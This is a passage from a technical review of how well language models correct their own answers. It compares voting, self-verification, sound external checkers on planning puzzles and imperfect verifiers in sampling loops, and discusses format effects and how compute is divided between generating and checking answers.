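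No method was reliably better than voting in 36 comparisons. In all 18 comparisons where a model inspected its own work, it scored lower than voting. At 7 billion parameters, *Self-Refine* and a version of *Reflexion* that always retried were still 3.6 to 10.1 points behind. With ordinary *Reflexion*, the smallest model judged every first answer correct and never retried, so its detection and false-alarm rates were both zero. It scored well for the compute it used because it made only one attempt.

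Mirzaei also compared two ways of choosing from the same eight samples. With the smallest model, taking the most common answer beat asking the model to pick the best one by 8.0 and 11.3 points on the two benchmarks. With the largest, the gaps were only 2.0 and 1.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The tests covered only small models and mathematics, and the results do not rule out a benefit from a separately trained verifier or a tool.

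To settle the original claim, a developer would build three versions of the loop, devote the same extra resources to the verifier in the first, the reviser in the second and the generator in the third, and compare them with each other and with voting. Oracle verdicts can show when even large improvements to the verifier would help little, but they can't replace the first version because they aren't available for new questions.

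### Rates that move together

The one-point values hold only if a developer can improve one part without changing the other rates. In practice, the rates often change together. In Zhou and colleagues' mathematics tests, the same verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Wrong answers from weak generators often contained contradictions or other obvious errors, while those from strong generators carried an early mistake through a consistent argument.

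That effect could reverse the ranking in the invented example. Raising first-attempt accuracy to 75% gave a final accuracy of 78.75% only because detection stayed at 60%. If the stronger generator's errors were subtler and detection fell to 20%, final accuracy would be 73.75%, slightly lower than with the old generator and perfect verdicts.

A stronger verifier may add little when the generator is strong or the problem is very hard. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B as verifiers and found that GPT-4o's advantage shrank in both cases, and that neither model helped much on the hardest problems. Verifiers also rejected correct answers more often as problems got harder. They often solved the problem themselves to check an answer, and in 39% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems, their own solution contained a mistake.

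Repair can also become harder as the generator improves. DeepSeek answered 94% of Li's arithmetic problems correctly and GPT-3.5 answered 66%, but DeepSeek corrected a smaller share of its errors. Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. The evidence is weak, because the uncertainty ranges overlap and the models themselves classified their errors as calculation, logic or interpretation errors.

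A better verifier raises a similar problem, because the errors it newly catches may be harder to fix than the ones the old verifier caught. In the example, perfect verdicts gave 75% on the assumption that the reviser could fix half of all wrong answers. If it could fix half of those the old verifier caught but only a tenth of the rest, perfect verdicts would give 67%. An experimenter can avoid this overestimate by measuring repair separately on the newly detected errors.

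Rates can also shift when only the mix of questions changes. Reitich used measured rates to predict accuracy on new arithmetic problems of five difficulty levels. The average error was 0.8 points when the new problems had the same mix of levels as the ones used to measure the rates, and 7.1 points when they all came from a single level. Measuring the rates separately for each level reduced the single-level error to 3.8 points.

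A verifier that explains its rejections further complicates the comparison, because its feedback affects repair and damage as well as detection. When Li gave models their own guesses about where an error was, GPT-3.5's repair rate fell from 27% to 16% and Claude 3 Haiku's fell from 29% to 13%. DeepSeek's rose from 17% to 27%, a difference of three problems.

Extra material can also make a model break more correct answers. Reitich asked Llama 3.2 to revise 357 programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them when given only the task and the program, and 100 when also given material written by Mistral. The wording of the request also matters. Zhang gave 11 models five revision prompts for the same first answers to yes-or-no questions. Average accuracy fell with all five prompts, and fell least with the neutral one. The prompts that pushed harder for a change spoiled more answers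 than they fixed.

A test of a new verifier should therefore compare its verdicts alone with its verdicts plus feedback, using the same reviser for both. Otherwise, better feedback could be mistaken for more accurate verdicts.

### Format repair that looks like self-correction

Some apparent repairs do not change the answer. A scoring program usually looks for the final answer in a set format and marks a response wrong if it finds none. If the first response reaches its length limit before stating its answer and the revision states that answer in the right format, the program counts a wrong answer as corrected. This makes first-attempt accuracy look too low and the repair rate too high.

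Chen and colleagues measured how much of self-correction's effect on accuracy comes from changes in whether the scoring program can read the answer. They tested Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma-4 on 29 combinations of model, task and prompt. The tasks included arithmetic, code and multiple-choice questions. Each model answered, then reviewed its work up to twice with no outside information. They split the change in accuracy into three parts: changes where the program could read both answers (the content effect), gains where it could read only the revision, and losses where it could read only the first answer.

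The largest gain among the 29 was 14.5 points, for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, where the content effect was only 0.7 points. In the 12 combinations where at least 5% of first answers were unreadable to the program, format effects were larger than content effects by a median of 5.5 points.

Format problems can also produce a false loss. With an early set of prompts, revision appeared to lower the 4-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score by 6.8 points, because many revisions ran out of space before giving an answer. With clearer prompts and more space, revision appeared to raise the score by 1.0 point. The content effect was −0.3 points both times.

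An answer might change just as it becomes readable, so Chen and colleagues ran a control that kept the reasoning the models had already written and forced each model to finish with an answer in a valid form. Where at least 8% of first answers had been unreadable, this closed a median of 71% of the gap between the total gain and the content effect. The gain on MMLU fell from 14.5 points to 5.3. The remainder could be real correction that the content measure misses, or it could result from prompting the model again for its answer.

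Revision did change the content of some answers. On TriviaQA, a test of short factual answers, it gave the 4-billion-parameter model a content gain of 3.0 points. The two smallest models changed readable answers far more often than the larger ones, usually for the worse. Two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B, gained 8.0 to 27.5 points in total, but their content effect was zero. The evidence from these two models is weaker because the content effect excludes questions with unreadable first answers, which made up 22% to 49% of their first answers.

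Chen and colleagues recommend that researchers report how many first and revised answers the scoring program could read, separate format effects from content effects, and check that separation by forcing answers into a valid format. When a confidence score decides which answers to revise, researchers should also choose that score before looking at the final test data. If a gain disappears under these checks, researchers should specify the answer format more clearly in the first prompt, which takes less compute than a second round with any verifier.

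## Planning puzzles: replacing the model's verdict with a sound checker

For some puzzles, a short program can check any answer perfectly, even on new problems with no answer key. Researchers can then replace a model's verdict with the program's and leave the generator unchanged. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) did this with the June 2023 version of GPT-4 in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*. They then also removed the feedback to find out how much of the improvement depended on it.

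### Four puzzles and a perfect checker

The researchers gave GPT-4 100 problems of each of four kinds:

- In the Game of 24, the player uses four given numbers and basic arithmetic to make 24.
- In graph colouring, the player colours a set of points so that no two connected points have the same colour. The prompt lists the connections and states how many colours are enough.
- In Blocksworld, the player plans a series of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks, one block at a time.
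- Mystery Blocksworld has the same rules, but unrelated words such as "attack" and "feast" replace the names of the moves.

Programs checked the arithmetic, compared the colours at both ends of every connection, and traced each plan move by move. These programs are *sound verifiers*, meaning they never accept a wrong answer, and they also accept every correct one.

In the self-verification condition, GPT-4 judged its own answer, explained any errors and tried again, for up to 15 rounds. In three other conditions, the sound checker judged the answer instead. Depending on the condition, it told GPT-4 only that the answer was wrong, described the first error, or listed every error. The prompt in all four conditions included GPT-4's earlier attempts. For plain resampling, the researchers sent the original question again each time, with no feedback or earlier attempts, until the checker accepted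 an answer or the tries ran out.

| Problems solved (%) | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| Most common of 15 answers, no checker | 6 | 14 | 42 | 4 |
| Self-verification | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Sound checker, "wrong" only | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Sound checker, first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Sound checker, all errors | – | 34 | 83 | 6 |
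| Resampling, up to 15 tries | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| Resampling, up to 25 tries | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |

Self-verification lowered accuracy on three of the four puzzles, while the sound checker raised it on all four. Majority voting made almost no difference, so extra guesses helped only when something could pick out the correct ones.

### How GPT-4 misjudged its answers

Stechly and colleagues also tested GPT-4's verdicts separately, mostly on correct and incorrect answers that they had constructed.

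| GPT-4's errors as a verifier | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 10.4% | 6.5% | 18.6% | 0.5% |
| Correct answers rejected | 20.7% | 95.8% | 15.5% | 97.1% |

GPT-4 rejected nearly every colouring, right or wrong, so its verdicts carried almost no information. When it happened to produce a correct colouring, it usually discarded that colouring and then produced a worse one.

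The low rate of false acceptances on the Game of 24 is also misleading. Judging by the detailed counts, GPT-4 accepted 35% of the wrong expressions it wrote itself, compared with 10% of those the researchers made. This fits the premise that the blind spots that cause a model's errors also keep it from noticing them, although some of the researchers' expressions were random and probably easier to reject.

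In one graph-colouring problem with 14 points and three colours, GPT-4's second attempt contained a single conflict, between points 3 and 11. GPT-4 correctly rejected the colouring, but its feedback was useless because it missed this conflict and reported three that did not exist.

| Points with the same colour | Connected? | GPT-4's feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 11 | Yes | Not mentioned |
| 2 and 3 | No | Reported as a conflict |
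| 7 and 11 | No | Reported as a conflict |
| 9 and 13 | No | Reported as a conflict |

Changing the colour of point 3 alone would have solved the puzzle. GPT-4 instead recoloured ten points. This removed the real conflict but created two new ones, and GPT-4 still had no valid colouring after the last round.

GPT-4 invented connections in its comments on 256 of 500 test colourings. On Blocksworld, it rejected 25 of 40 plans it had written that contained an impossible move, but it did not correctly explain the problem in any of them.

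### What feedback added to a perfect verdict

On graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, resampling did about as well as any kind of feedback. On the Game of 24, it achieved about 70% of the gain from first-error feedback with the same number of tries, and exceeded that gain with 25 tries. Extra tries take fairly little compute because the prompt does not grow with each attempt. Most of the improvement therefore came from repeated guessing and a reliable verdict, and explaining the errors added little.

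Blocksworld is an exception. Accuracy rose to 87% when the checker identified the first impossible move, compared with 60% when it reported only that the plan was wrong and 68% with resampling. With 100 problems per puzzle, chance could explain a difference of a few points, but it is unlikely to explain the 19-point gap over resampling. Detailed feedback can therefore improve accuracy even when the verdict is already perfect, as it also did in one experiment on hard mathematics.

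In this comparison, a program gave GPT-4 feedback that was always accurate. GPT-4 often failed to benefit from these good explanations, so there is little reason to expect its own, less accurate ones to help more. But unlike a model in *Reflexion*, GPT-4 did not write a reflection before each new attempt, so the experiment does not test that step directly.

It also does not compare a better verifier with a better generator, because GPT-4 wrote every answer. With a sound checker, the score from resampling equals the generator's *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one of its samples is correct. If GPT-4 had a 16% chance of solving every graph-colouring problem on each try, 15 tries would solve about 93% of them. The actual figure was 40%, so there must have been many problems that GPT-4 almost never solved, and no verdict could help with those. On the Game of 24, coverage rose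 from 5% with one try to 28% with 15, 42% with 25 and 70% with 150.

### Teaching the model to check

A developer can sometimes improve the verifier without an outside program. When Stechly and colleagues asked GPT-4 to reason step by step before judging an expression in the Game of 24, it accepted only 0.2% of wrong expressions and rejected 4.3% of correct ones. The self-verification loop then solved 32% of problems instead of 3%, close to the 38% it solved with a sound checker and first-error feedback. The longer checks required about 17 times as much output. The same change failed on graph colouring, where GPT-4 still rejected 60% of correct colourings and the loop solved no problems.

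Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) got much better results on planning with models from 2024 in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*. They told Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to look up the conditions each move in a plan requires, check whether they hold, and write out the resulting state. The model saw its rejected plans and its critiques before trying again, for up to ten rounds. On Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, accuracy rose from 49.8% to 89.3% when the model took a majority vote over five critiques of each plan. Replacing the critiques with a sound checker raised accuracy only slightly more, to 91.5%.

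The checking instructions were essential. Bohnet and colleagues tested this on 1,000 problems with three to seven blocks, keeping the planning prompt the same while progressively removing instructions from the checking prompt.

| Checking prompt | First plan (%) | Final plan (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the puzzle and step-by-step procedure | 55.7 | 79.5 |
| Procedure without the rules | 56.0 | 74.4 |
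| Only an instruction to verify each move | 55.2 | 64.0 |
| Only a general instruction to reason through the plan | 56.1 | 57.5 |

This is good evidence that better checking can improve a loop considerably without changing the generator. It does not separate the effect of the checker's verdicts from the effect of its feedback, and the main comparisons lack a plain-resampling condition, so some of the improvement may come from extra attempts.

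On harder tasks, the planner became the main limit. In a difficult version of Logistics, a puzzle about delivering packages by truck and plane, self-critique raised accuracy from 18.9% to 32.8%. With the sound checker, accuracy reached only 38.8%, so most problems remained unsolved despite perfect verdicts.

### Stronger generators

OpenAI's o1 models, released in 2024, write long hidden reasoning before they answer. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) tested them on the same kinds of puzzle. On three kinds of puzzle, an o1 model working alone solved more problems than GPT-4 had with a perfect checker.

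| Problems solved (%) | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with a sound checker, best result | An o1 model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 16 | 44 | 96 (o1-mini) |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 87 | 97.8 (o1-preview) |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 14 | 52.8 (o1-preview) |

The comparison is rough because the o1 tests used larger sets of problems and some different prompts. An o1 model may also check its work within its hidden reasoning, so its advantage may not come only from better generation. Still, the comparison is strong evidence against the idea that a better verifier always helps more than a better model. Accounting for cost does not obviously reverse the result. By Valmeekam and colleagues' figures, o1-preview cost about $42 per 100 problems, while 25 GPT-4 answers to each problem would have cost $45. Resampling would usually have cost less because it stops at the first correct answer, but it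 solved only 72% of the Blocksworld problems.

On a calendar scheduling task, GPT-4o-mini with a sound checker did slightly better than o1-mini, a larger and more expensive model. GPT-4o-mini scheduled 97% of meetings correctly for $2.48, making up to 50 attempts with the checker, while o1-mini scheduled 94% correctly for $2.70.

Valmeekam and colleagues also added sound checkers to both o1 models on harder problems, stopping when further rounds brought little improvement.

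| Problems solved (%) | o1-preview alone | o1-preview with checker | o1-mini alone | o1-mini with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, plans of 20 or more moves | 23.6 | 98.2 | 0.9 | 10.0 |
| Sokoban | 12.7 | 43.6 | 10.9 | 12.7 |
| Graph colouring, 20 points | 64 | 94 | 50 | 84 |

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a grid, and a bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The two models solved almost the same share of puzzles on their first attempt, but the checker helped o1-preview far more, so first-attempt accuracy alone does not predict how much a perfect verdict will add. The checker also gave feedback, and there was no condition in which the models resampled without feedback, so these results do not show whether o1-preview used the explanations or just guessed better on later tries.

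Better prompting can also strengthen a generator. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (Sel, Jia and Jin, 2025) puts worked examples of search in the prompt, including dead ends and returns to earlier states. With this prompt, the model solved 70% of Game of 24 problems without an outside checker, matching what GPT-4 achieved with 150 short guesses and a sound checker. Examples with largely random search steps worked almost as well as examples that followed human intuition, which suggests that the model benefited mainly from seeing how to search.

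Reasoning models still make the kind of mistake that GPT-4 made on graph colouring, though the best do so rarely. In *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, Heyman and Zylberberg (2025) asked six models whether graphs of eight points could be coloured with four colours. All the models whose reasoning the researchers could examine sometimes invented connections between points. In one set of tests, DeepSeek-R1 wrongly called a graph impossible to colour 39 times, and in 33 of those cases its answer would have been right if the invented connections had existed. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, made no errors on the same set. A program that checks colourings would not settle these cases, because an answer of "impossible" contains no colouring to check.

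### LLM-Modulo and tasks without a perfect checker

The Arizona State University group behind the GPT-4 experiments recommends building systems around outside checkers. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) describes a design in which a language model proposes plans and a set of critics examines them. "Hard" critics are programs that test correctness, while "soft" critics judge qualities such as style and can be language models. A controller combines their comments into the next prompt, and the system returns a plan only when every hard critic accepts it.

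This design guarantees that any returned plan satisfies the hard critics' rules, but not that the system will find such a plan, since the language model must eventually propose a valid one. On a benchmark where the model plans a trip through ten cities, four rounds with critics raised o1-preview's score from 4% to only 15.5%.

Conventional planning programs are a simpler option for the classical puzzles. One of them, Fast Downward, solved every standard Blocksworld and Logistics problem in the o1 study in about a tenth of a second each. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that such programs are far more efficient where they apply, and intend LLM-Modulo for problems that are harder to state formally. *SokoBench* (2026) also uses the name LLM-Modulo, but for a system in which a model describes a Sokoban puzzle in a formal language and a conventional planner solves it. Because the planner generates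 the plans, this system does not test the value of checking a model's plans.

The main obstacle is the shortage of sound checkers. *Verbalized Algorithms* (2025) argues that tasks involving human emotion or ethics may have no formal definition of a correct answer, and that even when a checker exists, it can check only what its formal language can express. Kambhampati and colleagues expect many real tasks to rely on partial critics, which can find faults in a plan but can't certify that it is correct. A wrong plan could pass all of them, and repeated guessing would give wrong plans more chances to pass.

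## Choosing among many attempts with an imperfect verifier

A system that samples answers until an imperfect verifier accepts one may stop on a wrong answer. How often this happens depends on the generator as well as the verifier.

### The odds that an accepted answer is correct

Yu and colleagues' formula for accepted steps also applies to whole answers. Suppose a system samples answers to one problem until the verifier accepts one, and each answer is correct with probability a. Rewritten as odds, the formula gives the balance of correct to wrong among accepted answers:

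odds = a/(1 − a) × (1 − f)/(1 − r)

The generator determines a/(1 − a), and the verifier determines (1 − f)/(1 − r). Odds of 9 mean nine correct answers for every wrong one, so 90% are correct.

| Change | Generator's odds | Verifier's factor | Accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (a = 50%, r = 90%, f = 10%) | 1 | 9 | 90% |
| Halve the missed errors (r = 95%) | 1 | 18 | 94.7% |
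| Double the generator's odds (a = 67%) | 2 | 9 | 94.7% |
| Halve the false alarms (f = 5%) | 1 | 9.5 | 90.5% |

Halving the missed errors has the same effect as doubling the generator's odds because the formula multiplies the two factors. In this example, raising detection from 90% to 95% helps as much as raising first-attempt accuracy from 50% to 67%.

Halving the false alarms adds little because the system can simply sample again after a wrongful rejection. False alarms matter more when attempts are scarce. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a system that can make at most N attempts:

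probability of returning a correct answer = p × [1 − (1 − s)^N]

Here p is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and s is the probability that the verifier accepts any one attempt. In the starting example, p is 90% and s is 50%, so the system returns a correct answer 45% of the time with one attempt, 79% with three and 87% with five. With one attempt, the system does worse than the generator alone, which is right 50% of the time, because the verifier rejects some correct answers and the system can't try again. Iyengar found the same problem on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark that tests whether coding agents can fix real software issues. When a language model filtered an agent's only attempt, the share of issues resolved fell from 32.5% to 25.1%.

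### Why later attempts are less trustworthy

The odds formula applies to one problem at a time, and some problems are much harder than others. With the verifier in the starting example, if the generator solves a problem 1% of the time, 8% of accepted answers are correct. If the generator never solves it, every accepted answer is wrong, and more samples only make it more likely that a wrong answer passes.

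Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, model a set of programming problems of which 58% are easy and 42% are hard. The generator solves an easy problem 87% of the time and a hard one 13% of the time. The verifier accepts every correct program and rejects 75% of wrong ones. These values come from Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with extra tests. They imply the following results for the first three attempts:

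| Attempt | Accepts a correct program (% of all problems) | Accepts a wrong program (% of all problems) | Share of programs accepted on this attempt that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 55.9 | 11.0 | 84% |
| Second | 8.5 | 6.1 | 58% |
| Third | 2.8 | 3.9 | 42% |

The system finishes most easy problems on the first attempt, so later attempts are mainly on hard ones. By the third attempt, it accepts more wrong programs than correct ones. With unlimited attempts, it would solve 72% of problems and accept wrong programs for the other 28%. Applying the odds formula to the average first-attempt accuracy of 56% would give 84%, which is too high because the average doesn't account for how much harder some problems are.

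Extra attempts never reduce the expected number of correct results, so they do no harm if wrong programs are harmless. The system in the table should stop after two attempts if a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, and after one attempt if it does twice as much harm.

Stroebl and colleagues also found low limits on the number of useful attempts with real samples. They drew 200 programs per problem from four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models, used the original HumanEval tests as the verifier, and checked which programs were really correct with the extended tests. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models. At lower penalties, the best number could be much higher for the Code Llama models.

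For example, one program was supposed to return only the positive numbers in a list, but it also converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

These errors can prevent a weak model from matching a stronger one such as GPT-4o, however many programs it samples. This happens when the weak model's programs that pass the tests are correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts. Stroebl and colleagues found that this was true of many weaker models. The effect came largely from coding problems with poor tests, so better tests could raise the accuracy that weaker models can reach by sampling more.

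They also found that passing programs from weaker models were more likely to be wrong. Iyengar measured a different rate, the share of wrong programs that pass, and found that it rises with the generator's strength, from 1.5% for the small model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. These findings can both be true because strong models write far fewer wrong programs. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 85%, and the tests accept every correct program. With Iyengar's two rates, 88% of the weak model's passing programs would be correct, compared with 95% of the strong model's.

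### Coverage and selection

A system can draw a fixed number of samples and pick one, instead of stopping at the first accepted answer. Its accuracy cannot exceed coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, because a verifier can only pick from the answers the generator wrote.

Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the samples, can be much higher than the accuracy of the answers finally selected. Iyengar analysed samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 problems from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. On average, the model solved a problem in 27% of its tries. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten tries would have covered 96% of them, but they covered only 61% because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. With thousands of samples, coverage reached 98%, while the accuracy of majority voting stayed near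 43%.

Much of that 55-point gap is probably out of reach even for a better verifier. Suppose only one sample in 1,000 is correct. A verifier that accepts every correct answer would still have to reject 99.9% of wrong ones for an accepted answer to have a 50% chance of being right.

The gap is smaller with fewer samples. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, GPT-5.4-mini wrote eight answers to each of 86 problems from AIME, a high-school mathematics competition. At least one answer was correct on 54.7% of the problems, but the model picked a correct one on only 41.9%. It recovered 36% of the improvement possible with perfect selection, and Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43%. Majority voting did not close the gap either.

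*The Self-Verification Cliff* presents this as an argument for outside verification, but the counts suggest that a better generator would also help. GPT-5.4-mini had a correct answer available on 47 problems and picked one on 36, so perfect selection would have gained 11 problems. On the remaining 39 problems, it had no correct answer to pick. The evidence about which outside verifier to use is limited, since the stronger verifier's gain of 3.5 points is three problems and the weaker one's loss of 2.3 points is two. The claim that the gap widens as generators improve is based on two models.

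### Using the verifier's comments to write new candidates

Selection cannot exceed coverage, but a verifier's comments may help the generator write a correct answer after all its first attempts have failed. Tomihari and Ichikawa (2026), in *LLM-as-an-Improver*, built a system in which one model performs every step:

1. It writes several candidates and scores each against a list of criteria.
2. If the best score is low or too many judgements remain uncertain, it writes up to three more candidates. One repairs the top candidate, one repairs the runner-up, and one takes a new approach that aims to avoid the likely failures.
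3. It discards duplicates and unusable answers, including programs that fail the public tests.
4. It chooses between the original winner and the remaining new candidates.

The clearest results come from LiveCodeBench, a set of 1,055 programming problems, with five initial candidates for each.

| Result | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| First candidate correct | 83.2% | 78.1% |
| Selection from the five candidates | 87.6% | 78.6% |
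| Coverage of the five candidates | 88.9% | 79.6% |
| Selection with new candidates added | 88.9% | 79.5% |
| Problems on which all five candidates were wrong | 117 | 215 |
| Of those problems, solved by a new candidate | 18 | 7 |

With Gemma, ordinary selection was already within 1.3 points of coverage, so a perfect selector could have added little. The new candidates solved 18 problems that had no correct initial candidate, but the system also gave wrong answers to 18 problems that did have one, so its total only equalled the original coverage. With Qwen, it gained seven problems and lost eight in the same way, finishing one problem below the original coverage.

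Across two models and eight benchmarks, the system did better than selection alone in nine of 16 comparisons, tied in four and did worse in three. Some differences are tiny. Qwen's 2.5-point gain on AMC, another mathematics competition, amounts to one problem. Tomihari and Ichikawa did not test a version that simply drew three more samples, so the recoveries may have come from the extra attempts rather than the verifier's comments. The selection-only system also scored candidates differently.

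### Matching the verifier to the generator

Before building a sampling system, a developer can estimate how much a particular verifier would help a particular generator. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines *verifier gain* as the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the generator's first-attempt accuracy. In the starting example, it is 90% minus 50%, or 40 percentage points. Calculating it requires only one round of verdicts on answers whose correctness is known. Across 144 pairs of models, verifier gain predicted the improvement from resampling, and did so better with up to ten attempts than with three.

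Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine benchmarks. Verifier gain was smallest when a model judged its own answers, larger when it judged answers from another model in the same family, and largest when it judged answers from a model in a different family. Verifiers also accepted more wrong answers when the generator's solutions resembled their own.

Training models to reason made them better at solving problems and at judging answers from other model families, but it reduced the gain from judging their own. One possible reason is that these models already check their work as they write, so a separate check adds less. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

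The advantage of using a verifier from another model family may come partly from differences in generator strength. A strong model that judges itself is judging a strong generator, but its average over other families includes many weaker generators, which make more errors and more obvious ones. The results therefore do not show how much a developer would gain by replacing self-checking with an equally strong model from another family.

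Generator strength mattered a lot in tests by Zhou and colleagues, where one verifier caught 68% of a weak generator's errors but only 17% of a strong one's. By the odds formula, even if the verifier had accepted every correct answer, its acceptance would have multiplied the odds that an answer was correct by 3.1 for the weak generator and by only 1.2 for the strong one.

On harder problems, verifiers rejected correct answers more often but did not consistently catch more or fewer wrong ones. On problems of medium difficulty, models that were better at solving the problems were also steadily better at judging answers. On hard mathematics problems, however, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65% as models became more capable, compared with 50% for guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected.

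Lu and colleagues found larger gains on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than on questions about science or general knowledge, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it.

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied generator and verifier size separately. They tested Qwen-2 base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions, on the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K. The verifier scored each answer, and the system kept the high-scoring ones. The table shows how many points more accurate the kept answers were than the full set.

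| Generator size (parameters) | 0.5B verifier | 1.5B verifier | 7B verifier | 72B verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.6 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 21.6 |
| 1.5B | 0.1 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 15.1 |
| 7B | −1.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| 72B | −3.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

The largest verifier added 21.6 points to the smallest generator but only 2.3 when the same model generated the answers. The table shows gains rather than final accuracy, so it does not show that a small generator with a large verifier is the best combination. A developer who can run the 72B model as a verifier could also use it to write the answers.

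A verifier can also add less because the generator makes fewer errors. In the starting example, the verifier adds 40 of a possible 50 points, or 80%. If the generator were right 90% of the time and the verdict rates stayed the same, the verifier would add only 8.8 points, but that is 88% of the possible 10. Song and colleagues calculate a similar measure, the relative gap, for models that judge their own answers. With some verification prompts, the relative gap rose steadily with the computation used to train the model, although the gap in points did not.

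These results appear to conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that strong reasoning models gain little from judging themselves. However, Song and colleagues tested older base models, which are less likely to check their work without being told to. They also found that when models train repeatedly on answers they have accepted, the gap falls to about zero within a few rounds, so self-judgement stops helping. The answers also become less varied.

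### Dividing computation between solving and checking

A language-model verifier uses computation that could instead generate more solutions. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compared majority voting with a system in which the same model, or a fine-tuned version of it, also judges each solution several times. With the same number of solutions, verification looked much better than voting. On MATH, with a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B judging each solution 32 times, verification needed a quarter as many solutions to match voting.

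That comparison leaves out the computation used for judging. Each judgement was about twice as long as a solution, so writing eight solutions and judging each 32 times takes as much computation as writing 520 solutions. When judging was counted, voting did better with small amounts of total computation and verification did better with large amounts.

| Model and benchmark | Compute needed to match voting's best result | Improvement over voting's best result | Compute needed for that improvement |
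|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 8 times as much | 3.8% | 128 times as much |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH | 64 times as much | 5.4% | 512 times as much |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4 times as much | 1.7% | 64 times as much |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 16 times as much | Nearly double the accuracy | 256 times as much |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4 times as much | 2.5% | 16 times as much |

Verification eventually does better than voting because voting stops improving. With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, voting levelled off at about 128 solutions, so further votes wasted computation. A verifier can still pick a correct answer that appears rarely, which helps most on hard problems.

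Singhi and colleagues estimated how to divide a growing compute budget between generating solutions and verifying them. With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, the best number of solutions grew in proportion to the budget raised to the power 0.57, and the best number of judgements per solution to the power 0.39. A budget ten times as large should therefore go towards about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many judgements of each. The quality of the judgements also mattered, as a fine-tuned verifier needed up to 16 times less computation than one without fine-tuning to reach the same accuracy.

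These tests support using compute to generate more solutions first and to verify them later. They do not show whether a larger generator would have been a better use of the large budgets, because each test used a single base model to generate and verify solutions.

The best division between generating answers and judging them also depends on whether repeated judgements correct one another's mistakes. Iyengar compared one judgement per answer with a majority vote over nine, choosing a judge at random from eight language models each time. On the science questions in GPQA, nine judgements raised accuracy by 1.2 points with four samples and by 4.8 points with 64. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, nine judgements changed accuracy by less than half a point.

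The odds formula explains the difference. On GPQA, nine judgements accepted 7% more of the correct answers and 25% fewer of the wrong ones, which would raise the odds by about 40%. On MATH-500, they accepted 2.6% more of the correct answers but 5.2% more of the wrong ones, which would lower the odds slightly. A third of the wrong MATH-500 answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so a vote among them often confirmed the mistake.

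Extra judgements can be a poor use of a limited budget even when they improve accuracy. Iyengar counted each judgement as equal to one sample. On GPQA, averaged over several budgets, always using nine judgements scored 3.8 points below the best possible allocation, and always using one scored 2.6 points below. On MATH-500, using a single judgement was almost as good as the best allocation.

Sampling from a second generator has a similar limit, because models tend to fail on the same problems. On MATH, the per-problem success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B had a correlation of 0.80. If their failures had been independent, mixing their samples would have raised coverage by about 5 points, but the actual gain was 1.6 points.

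*CoBa* (2026) recommends that developers next put more resources into verification if the samples include a correct answer but the system fails to select it, and into generation if the samples include no correct answer. Applying this rule requires problems with known answers.

Iyengar's planning method also starts from such problems. It estimates how often each generator is right and how often the verifier accepts correct and wrong answers, then chooses the allocation with the best predicted accuracy. On new problems, its best version came within 0.8 points of the best possible allocation in every setting, while each fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one setting.

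## Two loops with opposite limits: chemical data and school arithmetic

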